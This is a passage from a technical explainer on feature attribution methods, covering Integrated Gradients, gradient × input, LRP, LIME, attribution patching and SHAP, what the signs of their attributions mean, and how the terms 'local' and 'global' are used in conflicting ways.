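Cui and Fan want to judge explanations by attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the score difference they should explain. This is a useful check on the calculation, but it can't determine the signs of individual attributions, because completeness constrains only their sum. It also can't be used to choose a baseline, because Integrated Gradients with enough steps brings the error close to zero for almost any baseline.

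Sarpong and Commey reject zeros as the default baseline for images, calling them "almost always wrong", and prefer a blurred or average image. This is hard to reconcile with their view that different baselines answer different questions. A black image, which is not always the same as a baseline of zeros, is a reasonable baseline for someone who wants to know how a picture differs from black.

### Shifting every input by a constant

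Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show what happens when zero stops meaning black. Their test has three steps:

1. Train a network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white.
2. Add a constant m to every pixel. With m = −1, black becomes −1 and white becomes 0.
3. Correct the first layer for the shift. A unit in this layer calculates w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. Replace b with b − w·m.

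The unit now calculates w·(x + m) + b − w·m, which equals w·x + b. Everything after the first layer therefore stays the same, and the two networks make identical predictions. In the experiment, both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

A linear model with three pixels shows the effect on attributions:

| Pixel | Slope | Old value | Contrast with 0 | New value | Contrast with 0 | Contrast with −1 |
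|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Grey | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Black | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 3.8 | | −0.2 | 3.8 |

The shift does not change the slopes, but it changes every contrast with the zero baseline. The white pixel loses its attribution, the black pixel gains one, and the grey pixel's attribution changes sign. If the baseline moves with the data, from 0 to −1, the original contrasts return.

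Kindermans and colleagues got the same pattern with their network. The gradient maps were identical for both versions, but the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros differed. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value is black in both versions.

This last rule fails if the shift varies from pixel to pixel. The researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image and corrected the biases as before. The old black image became a checkerboard, so a uniform baseline set to the lowest value in the data no longer matched it. Integrated Gradients then gave a different map from before with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard showed up in the attributions. They also used a drawing of a cat to design a shift that would make gradient times input produce a map they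 chose, so someone who controls how the data are stored could plant a misleading explanation.

Adding the same pattern to the baseline solves the problem for any constant shift. The difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, and the corrected network has the same slopes at each shifted point on the path as the original network has at the unshifted point. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which also works for these shifts. Subtracting each pixel's average over the dataset removes any added constant, so zero always represents the average image.

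Higgs and colleagues describe a case where the meaning of zero changes without any intent to mislead. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations. In the original units, zero is a state outside the system's normal range. If the researcher standardises the data, zero becomes the average state. Gradient times input uses zero as the baseline in both cases, so standardising the data changes which state the input is compared with.

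The gradient passes the constant-shift test, but other changes to the data can affect it. Recording credit unused instead of credit used reversed the gradient's sign but did not change the contrast.

### A defect, or part of the question

Kindermans and colleagues treat the changed attributions as a sign that the method is unreliable. They propose input invariance, the requirement that an attribution method respond to a transformation of the data only as the model does. Since the two networks make the same predictions, their attributions should match. They add that users can easily misrepresent a model when they don't understand what a particular baseline implies.

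Merrick and Taly see the baseline as part of the question. They cite psychology research which found that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, people would explain why an essay received a B+ by comparing it with essays that received an A−, not with every essay. Mamalakis and colleagues similarly show mathematically that even weight times value, the obvious attribution in a linear model, assumes a baseline of zero. Higgs and colleagues think that requiring the user to choose a baseline may be an advantage, because it makes the question explicit.

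The arithmetic supports this second view. In the constant-shift test, a baseline of zeros means black for the first network and white for the second, so the two sets of attributions measure contrast with different images. They agree once the baseline represents the same image for both networks. The test does show that "we used a baseline of zeros" is an incomplete description unless readers also know how the data were encoded.

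Some baselines are still better than others. A comparison with imaginary people who all have capital gains is well defined, but few people would want to know the result. If a baseline is unlike anything in the training data, the attributions also depend on how the network behaves where training didn't constrain it.

Views differ on how many baselines a classifier needs. Mamalakis and colleagues think one neutral baseline should be enough, since users already know the alternatives from the classes. Merrick and Taly's loan model suggests otherwise. It has only two classes, default and no default, but comparing the rejected applicant separately with all applicants and with accepted applicants gave usefully different explanations.

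In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by the choices behind them, such as the baseline, the path and the meaning of a missing feature. They count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline, or if they present their attributions as the only correct ones. Otherwise, Sarpong and Commey call it "the correct behaviour".

### What to report so that readers can interpret a sign

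Sarpong and Commey turn their taxonomy into a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. Four of them largely determine what a sign means:

| Item | What to state | Why the sign depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the score | A positive attribution is bad news for a borrower if the score is the probability of default, and good news if it is the probability of repayment. |
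| R2 | The features and how the display treats them | Absolute values remove the sign, and adding up a group of pixels can cancel opposite signs. |
| R3 | The baseline or sample of baselines | It completes the phrase "instead of". |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP with conditional expectations can give a sign to a feature that the model ignores. |

The other items cover the path or sampling design, the method's mathematical properties, approximation error, sanity checks, tests of quality and known failure modes. Approximation error (R7) can also determine an attribution's sign. In the bike rental example, the attribution of −10 has an interval from −36 to 15, so its sign isn't reliable.

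One of Sarpong and Commey's examples is a credit model explained with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. The score is the probability of default, and the baseline is 1,000 records from the training data, whose values replace those of absent features. A positive attribution for income therefore means that the applicant's income raised the predicted risk of default on average, compared with the incomes in those records.

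The checklist doesn't ask authors to say in words what a positive number means. A plain gradient has no baseline, so R3 would stay empty, and readers would have to know that the sign describes the effect of a small change rather than a comparison with a baseline. Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and adding an item that asks for this explanation would close the gap.

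## Methods that do not fall cleanly on one side

To say in words what a positive attribution means, authors need to know whether their method measures slopes or contrasts. Researchers disagree about this for some popular methods, and other methods come in versions that measure different things. Four tests help to place a method:

| Test | Question | Slope | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Does the attribution change with the baseline? | No | Yes |
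| Unit | Is it in units of the score? | No | Yes |
| Zero | Is it zero when the feature equals its baseline value? | Not in general | Usually |
| Sum | Do the attributions add up to a score difference? | Not in general | Often |

The baseline and unit tests together determine what an attribution measures. An attribution that doesn't depend on a baseline can't be a contrast. If an attribution does depend on a baseline, its units show which kind it is. With the units of a slope, it is an average slope, as in the pseudo-local variant of Integrated Gradients. With the units of the score, it measures or estimates a contrast.

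The unit test isn't enough by itself, because a slope multiplied by a fixed step also has the units of the score. Suppose credit history has a standard deviation of 4 years among the lender's applicants. The slope of 0.2 points per year then becomes 0.8 points per standard deviation, whether the lender records years or months. But the 0.8 describes a move away from the applicant's present value, not a comparison with a baseline.

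Some methods have a hidden baseline that users can't change. The constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues can reveal it, because the shift changes attributions measured against a hidden baseline of zero but leaves slopes unchanged.

The zero and sum tests are not conclusive. SHAP can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that equals its average. For the model x², with reference inputs of −1 and 1, an input of 0 gets −1, because its score is 0 and the references both score 1. A slope can also be zero because of saturation, whatever the baseline is. Occlusion measures contrasts, but its attributions can add up to more than the difference in score from the baseline, as they did for the product x₁·x₂. Slopes can add up to that difference by coincidence, as they do for x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero.

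### Gradient × input

Gradient × input multiplies each feature's value by its slope at the input. Ancona and colleagues call it a global method, their term for baseline-oriented, because a feature's value is also its difference from a baseline of zero. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) cites them for the distinction but lists gradient × input as a local method, based on infinitesimal changes. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) puts it in a separate group of "fixed-reference" methods.

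The decisive tests support Ancona and colleagues, because shifting the data changes the result of gradient × input and the feature's unit cancels out. But Shih and colleagues are right that the calculation uses the slope at only one point. The method therefore estimates a contrast with zero by assuming that the slope stays the same between the input and zero.

This assumption can produce the wrong sign. For f(x) = 4x − x² at x = 3, gradient × input gives 3 × (−2) = −6, while the true contrast with zero is +3. The −6 would be correct for the tangent at x = 3, the line 9 − 2x, which equals 9 at zero, where f equals 0.

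Multiplying a gradient by a feature that is never negative, such as pixel brightness, can't reverse the gradient's sign. A heatmap of gradient × input therefore has the same signs as a heatmap of the gradient alone, except at black pixels, where it is zero. These signs correctly show whether a small increase in brightness would raise or lower the output, but they may be wrong about whether the pixel raised or lowered the output compared with black.

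The estimate is exact for linear models and for networks that consist only of ReLUs and weighted sums without biases, though most trained networks have biases. In a network without them, doubling the input doubles every internal value, so no ReLU switches on or off between zero and the input. The gradient therefore stays constant, and gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

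Koenen and Wright compared the methods on simulated data with a known formula, y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄ plus noise, in which x₂ averages 2. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples. The gradient for x₂ was close to 1 for every example, while gradient × input varied with the value of x₂. Integrated Gradients gave similar results to gradient × input with a baseline of zero, but lower ones for x₂ with a baseline of average values. If x₂ is 1.5 and the network has learned the formula accurately, the three answers are:

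| Method | Attribution for x₂ = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 |
| Gradient × input | +1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from the average | −0.5 |

Koenen and Wright conclude that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from measuring different effects, not from differences in quality. They write that gradient × input gives exactly the distribution of effects they expected relative to zero. This is true for the linear features. For the squared feature, gradient × input on an accurate network gives x₃ × 2x₃ = 2x₃², which has the right sign but is twice the true contrast, x₃².

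### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and works back through the network, dividing each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to each incoming value times its weight. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a unit, and the unit has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2. The ε-rule adds a small number to the total contribution to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

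Biases can also absorb relevance. If the same unit has a bias of 4, its total is 8. With a relevance of 8, the inputs again receive 6 and −2 and the bias receives the other 4, so the inputs' attributions no longer add up to the score.

Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP's ε-rule multiplies the input by a modified slope, in which the ratio of output to input replaces the slope at each nonlinear unit. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the slope. In a ReLU network, the ε-rule therefore gives the same result as gradient × input, apart from the small stabilising number. It has the same hidden baseline of zero and can give the same wrong signs.

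With other units, the signs can be wrong under both readings. A sigmoid unit converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its output always rises with its input. But its output is positive even when its input is negative, so the ratio can be negative. Take the model sigmoid(x₁ − 2x₂) at (1, 1), where the sum is −1 and the score is about 0.27:

| Feature | Slope | Contrast with zero (occlusion) | LRP |
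|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| x₂ | −0.39 | −0.46 | +0.54 |

The LRP values add up to the score, but both have the wrong sign. Starting from the sum instead of the probability avoids the problem here, but the same problem can occur at sigmoid units inside a network. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid units, which they explain by the ratio becoming very large when a unit's input is close to zero.

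Another rule, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the unit's relevance by α and divides the result among the positive contributions, then does the same with β for the negative ones. The two weights must add up to 1. For the unit without a bias:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
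| α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With α = 1, the second input gets an attribution of zero even though it lowered the unit's value. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, this setting replaced all the negative attributions with zero. Because the rule removes contradicting evidence from the map, a reader can't infer from its absence that nothing counted against the prediction. The attributions may still add up correctly, which is another reason to treat the sum test as only indicative.

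Koenen and Wright explain that LRP-αβ can be interpreted as comparing the input with a root point, which is an input at which the score is zero. The user doesn't choose the root point and usually never sees it, so it is also harder to say what the input is being compared with.

### LIME

LIME makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the scores. The linear model's weights are the attributions. Their meaning depends on how LIME alters the input.

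If the copies differ from the input by small numerical changes, the weights estimate slopes. For f(x) = 4x − x², a line fitted to the scores at 2.9, 3 and 3.1 has a weight of −2, the slope at 3. This version measures local sensitivity because it has no baseline and its weights change with the feature's unit.

The usual version for tables first sorts each numerical feature into ranges. The feature's weight then compares values in the same range as the input with values outside it. In the loan example, an applicant with 3 years of credit history might fall into a range of 0 to 5 years. The weight would then be negative even though the slope is +0.2, because applicants outside that range have longer histories and score higher.

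LIME for images also measures contrasts. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar colour.
2. Make 1,000 copies, switching each patch off with a probability of one half. A patch that is off takes its own average colour or a colour chosen by the user.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are on, giving more weight to copies with fewer patches off.

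They prove that for a linear model with many copies, the attribution of a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of

weight × (pixel value − replacement value)

This is exactly the contrast with the replacement image, and it doesn't depend on how strongly LIME favours copies close to the original. Take a patch of two grey pixels with values 0.4 and 0.8 and weights 2 and 3, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

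| Replacement | Attribution of the patch |
|---|---|
| Black | 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.2 |
| White | 2 × (−0.6) + 3 × (−0.2) = −1.8 |
| Average colour, 0.6 | 2 × (−0.2) + 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 |

Both slopes are positive throughout, so brightening either pixel would raise the score. The negative attribution with a white replacement means only that white pixels would have given a higher score. With the default replacement, a patch of uniform colour gets an attribution of zero however much the model relies on it, because replacing it changes nothing.

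For nonlinear models, Garreau and Mardaoui show that if LIME gives all copies nearly equal weight, a patch's attribution is the average score of the copies with that patch on minus the average score of those with it off. These attributions needn't add up to the drop in score when all the patches are switched off. Suppose a model returns 1 if it detects a shape and 0 otherwise, and it needs all three patches the shape covers to detect it. Each patch gets about ¼, for a total of ¾, although switching all three off lowers the score by 1.

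Garreau and Mardaoui also compared image LIME with Integrated Gradients, using LIME's replacement image as the baseline and adding up the attributions within each patch. They measured the overlap between the two methods' lists of the five most positive patches, from 0 for no patches in common to 1 for identical lists. The methods agreed closely on a simple network with one hidden layer, where the overlap was 0.99, but often chose different patches on the more complex Inception V3, where it was 0.35. Random choices would give about 0.05.

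*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduces LIME-G, a variant of LIME that differs only in filling the missing patches with realistic content from a generative model instead of grey.

Iselborn and colleagues nevertheless class both tabular and image LIME as local. Their definition of a local method involves a small increase in a feature, but image LIME switches patches off, which is not a small change and can brighten some pixels while darkening others. When they tested LIME on a linear model of skin images, its ratings depended on whether the replacement was the average of the dataset or of the explained image. They call the second choice more local, but it is still a baseline, though it may be closer to the input.

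### Attribution patching

Researchers also attribute scores to parts inside a model, such as a language model's neurons and its attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. Activation patching measures a part's effect by running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name. The researcher then reruns the original prompt, but replaces the part's activation (its internal value) with the one from the altered prompt. The effect is the resulting change in the score.

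This requires a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slopes on the original prompt:

estimated effect = slope × (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original prompt)

An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the products are added up. The estimate depends on the choice of altered prompt, has the units of the score, and is zero for a part whose activation is the same on both prompts. It is therefore an estimated contrast, like gradient × input but with an explicit baseline. The effects of separate swaps don't generally add up to the difference in score between the prompts, because the parts interact.

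The sign means the opposite of what it means in a baseline-oriented attribution. A positive effect means that swapping in the activation from the altered prompt would raise the score, so the present activation lowers it by comparison. Some researchers start from the altered prompt instead, which reverses the swap, and some measure an error that should be low instead of a score that should be high.

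### When the estimated effect has the wrong sign

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect as the estimate plus a curvature term and a remainder. For a single number a that changes by δ, the curvature term is half the rate at which the slope changes, times δ². The estimate has the wrong sign when the sum of the curvature term and the remainder has the opposite sign to the estimate and a larger magnitude.

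The model 4a − a² has no remainder, so it shows the effect of curvature alone. Its slope at a = 3 is −2, and the slope falls by 2 for each unit that a increases:

| New activation | Estimate | Curvature term | True effect | Curvature ÷ estimate, in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | +4 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | +6 | −9 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | −6 | −9 | −15 | 1.5 |

Zhang and Wang use the ratio in the last column to flag unreliable estimates. In this model, the sign can be wrong only if the ratio is above 1, and even then it may be right. For a new activation of 6, both terms are negative, so the estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude.

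They found a similar case in GPT-2, a small language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. One attention head, which detects repeated words, had a true effect of 0.765 but an estimated effect of 0.174. The ratio was 1.32, and the sign was correct. The error moved the head from 7th to 27th place in the ranking, where a researcher could overlook it. Adding the curvature term raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th place.

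Median errors were about 4–7% for attention heads and 33–35% for neurons patched before their own nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the rest of the network rather than the patched part. But when they patched neurons after the nonlinearity, the median error was only 4–6%, which suggests that the neuron's own nonlinearity also matters.

Adding the curvature term can also increase the error if the swap is large. On one task with the model Pythia-410M, the error for the five most important heads rose from 22% to 47%. Dividing the swap into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

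Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that attribution patching gave effects the wrong sign in a robot model, which predicts movements from camera images and a written instruction. They reversed directions in the instruction, for example replacing "left" with "right". They then inserted activations from the run with the correct instruction into the run with the wrong one and measured the error in the predicted movement. A negative effect means that the correct activation reduced the error. In four layers of the model π0.5, attribution patching estimated effects between about 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Anyone relying on the estimates would have concluded that restoring the correct activation made almost no difference or did slight harm.

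Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that a threshold or saturation is the cause. The correlation between estimated and true effects was only 0.089 for π0.5 but 0.946 for a second robot model, GR00T N1.7, so a good result on one model doesn't justify trusting the signs on another.

Their paper also shows how easy it is to confuse the sign conventions. They suggest that values are negative in some late layers because the wrong instruction sometimes brings the movement closer to the target, but under their formula that would make the value positive.

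Checking every estimate with a real swap would remove the errors, but it would take the computing time that the estimates save. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors of many parts have the same sign. They measure a small sample of parts exactly and add the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

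A shared error is most likely to give small estimates the wrong sign. If the true effects are typically 0.02 lower than the estimates, a part with an estimate of +0.01 probably has a negative effect, while a part with an estimate of +0.5 probably has a positive one. A large estimate can still have the wrong sign if its own error is unusually large, so a researcher who plans to rely on the sign should make the real swap and measure the effect.

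## Why "local" and "global" attribution are misleading names

Ancona and colleagues called slopes "local" attributions and contrasts "global" ones, but both words already had other meanings. In most of the field, a local explanation covers one prediction and a global explanation covers the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim used the words this way in February 2017, nine months before Ancona and colleagues posted their paper. Iselborn and colleagues cite Speith (2022) and Molnar (2025) for the same usage.

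Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, call a heatmap for one photograph local and a decision tree that describes the whole network global. Nielsen and colleagues use the words this way too, although their tutorial covers the same family of methods as Ancona and colleagues' paper.

The usual vocabulary is about how many predictions an explanation covers. Ancona and colleagues' vocabulary is about how far from the input the comparison reaches, which can be a tiny step or the whole distance to a baseline. The two distinctions are independent, so they form a grid:

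| | One prediction ("local explanation") | Many predictions or the whole model ("global explanation") |
|---|---|---|
| Slope ("local attribution") | Gradient | TCAV, which counts how often a slope is positive across a dataset |
| Contrast with a baseline ("global attribution") | Integrated Gradients | Average size of the SHAP values across a dataset |

Integrated Gradients is therefore a global attribution method that produces local explanations. In the loan example, the slope of 0.2 for credit history is a "local attribution", but it describes the whole model because a linear model has the same slope for every applicant. The contrast of −1.4 is a "global attribution" that explains only one applicant's score.

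### The same methods under opposite labels

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) combines Integrated Gradients, which it calls local, with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which it calls global. TCAV measures how the score responds when a network's internal values move slightly towards a concept, such as "stripes", and summarises the results over many images. In Ancona and colleagues' vocabulary, Integrated Gradients would be global because it measures contrasts, and TCAV would be local because it measures slopes.

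Koenen and Wright call plain gradients "unsuitable as local attribution methods" because a gradient doesn't give a feature's contribution to an individual prediction. Ancona and colleagues agree with that, but they use "local" differently. Their standard example of a local attribution method is the gradient.

The usual vocabulary doesn't distinguish slopes from contrasts, because it calls both "local" when they explain a single prediction. Sarpong and Commey, for example, use "local" in their title for a family that includes both plain gradients and KernelSHAP. They point out that researchers often report that these two methods disagree, but that agreement would be strange because the methods compute different quantities.

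### How the second usage changed as it spread

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) took the terms from Ancona and colleagues but wrote of local and global "explanations", phrases that usually mean something else. They warned readers that another paper defined the words differently, and advised comparing the two kinds of explanation separately because each captures something different.

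Their definition of "local" and "global" depends on a multiplication instead of a distance. A global explanation gives changes in the score directly, while users must first multiply a local one by the input, or by the input's difference from a baseline. Integrated Gradients therefore appears twice in their results, as local without the multiplication and as global with it.

Under this definition, a local explanation needn't describe small changes. Yeh and colleagues look for the attributions that best predict how the score responds to a chosen change in the input, and they call them local even if the change goes all the way to a baseline. For f(x) = 4x − x² at x = 3, with 0 as the baseline, the local explanation is the average slope, +1, which has the opposite sign to the slope at the input, −2.

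Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, treat the terms as two notions of importance. A feature is locally important if changing it strongly affects the output, and globally important if it contributes a large part of the output. They give each notion a formal property:

- **Weak dependence (local):** in a piecewise linear network, the attributions stay the same throughout each linear region.
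- **Completeness (global):** the attributions and the input together contain enough information to recover the score, or its difference from the baseline's score.

They prove that no method with one number per feature can have both weak dependence and completeness in general. But these properties don't exactly match Ancona and colleagues' definitions of local and global. Guided Backpropagation has weak dependence, so it counts as local, although its signs don't reliably show the direction of change. Occlusion is global by Ancona and colleagues' definition but lacks completeness. In the two-feature saturating model, it gives only zeros, and nobody could recover the score's rise of 1 from those.

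*Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) and Deng and colleagues follow Ancona and colleagues in calling gradient × input global, but Shih and colleagues do not. Deng and colleagues also mix the two vocabularies by shortening "global attribution explanation approach" to "global explanation methods", which most readers would take to mean methods that explain a whole model.

### What Captum means by "local"

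The developers of the software library Captum also follow the second usage in their documentation for Integrated Gradients. They explain the multiply_by_inputs setting with the sentence "In the literature this is also known as local vs global attribution," and call the result global with the final multiplication and local without it. They link to Ancona and colleagues' paper but don't mention that most of the literature uses the words differently.

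According to Captum's source code, turning the setting off gives the pseudo-local variant described earlier, which doesn't fit Ancona and colleagues' definition of a local attribution. A user who wants slopes at the input itself needs Captum's Saliency method with its absolute-value option turned off.

Turning the setting off also makes one of Captum's checks misleading. Users can ask for a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the attributions and the score difference, to see how accurate the approximation is. The code calculates this gap the same way whether or not it has done the multiplication. In the loan example, the slopes add up to −0.08 and the score difference is −0.9, so the check would report a gap of 0.82 even though every slope is exact.

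### Names based on the calculation

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides methods into "gradient-only" and "path-attribution" and correctly explains what the sign means for each group. These names are more helpful than "local" and "global" and don't clash with the usual vocabulary.

These names describe how a method calculates its numbers, which doesn't determine what the numbers mean. The chapter counts LIME as a path-attribution method, although LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the input and follows no path. The pseudo-local variant of Integrated Gradients follows a path but returns average slopes.

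Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, is in the gradient-only group. It works with feature maps, which are grids of internal values that show where in the image the network detects some pattern. The method has three steps:

1. Average the slopes of the class score over each feature map.
2. Multiply each map by its average slope, and add up the results.
3. Replace negative totals with zero.

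The second step multiplies slopes by values, as gradient × input does, so Grad-CAM estimates a contrast with feature maps of zeros. The third step removes all negative evidence, so the chapter's reading of a negative gradient never applies to a Grad-CAM map.

Koenen and Wright call plain gradients and SmoothGrad "prediction-sensitive" methods and gradient × input a "fixed-reference" method. "Fixed-reference" is a good name because it makes clear that there is a baseline and that users can't change it. "Prediction-sensitive" is easier to misread. Readers could think that the attributions depend on the prediction, but in a linear model the slopes are the same for every prediction. Koenen and Wright also count Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad as prediction-sensitive, although it doesn't consist of plain slopes, since it adds gradient × input to similar products for the network's biases.

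### Sensitivity and saliency

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, propose the terms "sensitivity" for how much a change in the input changes the output, and "saliency" for the effect of each word on the prediction. The gradient measures sensitivity, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients measure saliency. Bastings and Filippova explain that a model can be sensitive to changes at a position in a sentence, but whether the word there mattered to the prediction depends on which word it is.

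"Saliency" often means the gradient, which Bastings and Filippova would call sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps show the gradient's absolute values, and Captum's Saliency method also returns gradients. *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map" and "saliency map" as names for the same thing. Bastings and Filippova themselves discuss the gradient under the heading "Saliency Methods".

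"Sensitivity" has even more meanings:

| Term | Meaning | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How strongly the output responds to a change in the input | Bastings and Filippova |
| Sensitivity, or Sensitivity(a) | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the score differs too, that feature gets a nonzero attribution | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Sensitivity(b) | A feature that the model ignores gets zero | Schrouff and colleagues |
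| Sensitivity-n | The attributions of any n features add up to the effect of removing them together | Ancona and colleagues |
| Saturation sensitivity | A method looks beyond the slope where the score has levelled off | Srinivas and Fleuret |
| Conceptual sensitivity | The slope of the score towards a concept | Schrouff and colleagues |
| Max-sensitivity | The largest change in the attributions when the input changes slightly | Yeh and colleagues |

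Some of these meanings of "sensitivity" are quantities and others are requirements. The gradient measures sensitivity in Bastings and Filippova's sense but fails the requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues treat sensitivity as something that should usually be reduced. On handwritten digits, the gradient had a max-sensitivity of 0.86, compared with 0.23 for SmoothGrad.

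### Semi-local, pseudo-local and baseline-oriented

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues use "semi-local" for an explanation of a group of similar inputs. The term is useful because explanations can cover any number of predictions between one and all, but it doesn't distinguish slopes from contrasts. It can be misread as something between the two, such as an average slope over part of a path. It is also easily confused with Iselborn and colleagues' "pseudo-local", which refers to average slopes for a single input.

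Iselborn and colleagues replace "global attribution" with "baseline-oriented". This is the best of the proposed names for contrasts because it reminds readers to ask what the baseline was and has no competing meaning. It also works for methods that use no path or gradient, such as occlusion.

Iselborn and colleagues still use "local" for methods like the gradient, however, so half of the clash remains. Their paper's subtitle refers to "Local Feature Attribution Methods", which most readers would take to include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but they use the term to exclude those two. "Slope" would avoid the ambiguity for plain gradients, and "average slope" would be clearer than "pseudo-local".

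### Signs averaged over a dataset

"Global" can also refer to attributions averaged over many predictions. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) uses the clearer name "dataset-wise attribution". Such an average does not always have a sign, and when it does, the sign needs its own interpretation.

Signed SHAP values can cancel completely when averaged. Suppose a lender explains every applicant's score by comparing it with the scores of all the applicants. Each pair of applicants enters the average twice, once with each person as the reference. If Anna's shorter credit history gets an attribution of −1.4 with Ben as the reference, Ben's longer one gets +1.4 with Anna as the reference. Every feature's average over all the applicants is therefore exactly zero for any model, if the lender uses a version of SHAP that averages Baseline Shapley attributions.

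Analysts usually average the absolute values instead. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, point out that the resulting "global SHAP" ranking shows which features matter but not in which direction. They get the direction from a separate calculation:

1. Rank the features by their average absolute SHAP value and keep the top few.
2. Standardise these features and the model's predictions.
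3. Fit a linear model that predicts the original model's predictions from these features.
4. Report each coefficient with a confidence interval, along with how well the linear model fits and how stable its coefficients are.

A positive coefficient means that higher values of the feature go with higher predictions across the dataset, with the other selected features held fixed. The coefficient is not the slope for one person or a contrast with a baseline.

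Kim and colleagues applied this to a model of house prices in California:

| Feature | Average absolute SHAP value | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | +0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 |
| House age | 0.081 | +0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 |

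Average occupancy ranks second in importance, but its interval includes zero, so Kim and colleagues label its direction "Ambiguous". A feature can matter without having one overall direction if it raises some predictions and lowers others. For example, if the score is x² and x is spread evenly around zero, x has large SHAP values but a coefficient of zero.

This doesn't happen on every dataset. Across repeated runs on seven datasets, the average share of top features with an ambiguous direction ranged from zero on two of them to 36% on bike rentals. Even a clear coefficient is only a summary. The linear model for house prices explained about 77% of the variation in the predictions, and an individual house may still have a slope with the opposite sign.

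In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-2 Small's internal state into 32,768 separate features. They trained a linear classifier to recognise positive film reviews from these features and used SHAP to explain it. Their "global" attribution for a feature was its average signed SHAP value over 2,000 sentences, with 100 other sentences as references.

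For a linear classifier, they show that this average equals

weight × (feature's average in the 2,000 sentences − feature's average in the 100 sentences)

Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and averages 0.30 in the explained sentences. Its global attribution is +0.10 if it averages 0.25 in the reference sentences, but −0.10 if it averages 0.35 there. The feature pushes the classifier towards "positive" in both cases, and only the reference sample has changed. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both samples at random from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the averages, and therefore the attribution's sign, is largely due to chance.

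Their experiment fits this explanation. They increased 116 features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference from "awful" to "wonderful". They then calculated rank correlations between these effects and the numbers from the linear classifier:

| Number | Correlation with the signed effect | Correlation with the size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
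| Average SHAP value | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| Classifier's weight | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The average SHAP values partly indicated which features mattered but not the direction of their effects. The weights indicated direction better, as expected, since they are slopes and the experiment increased each feature.

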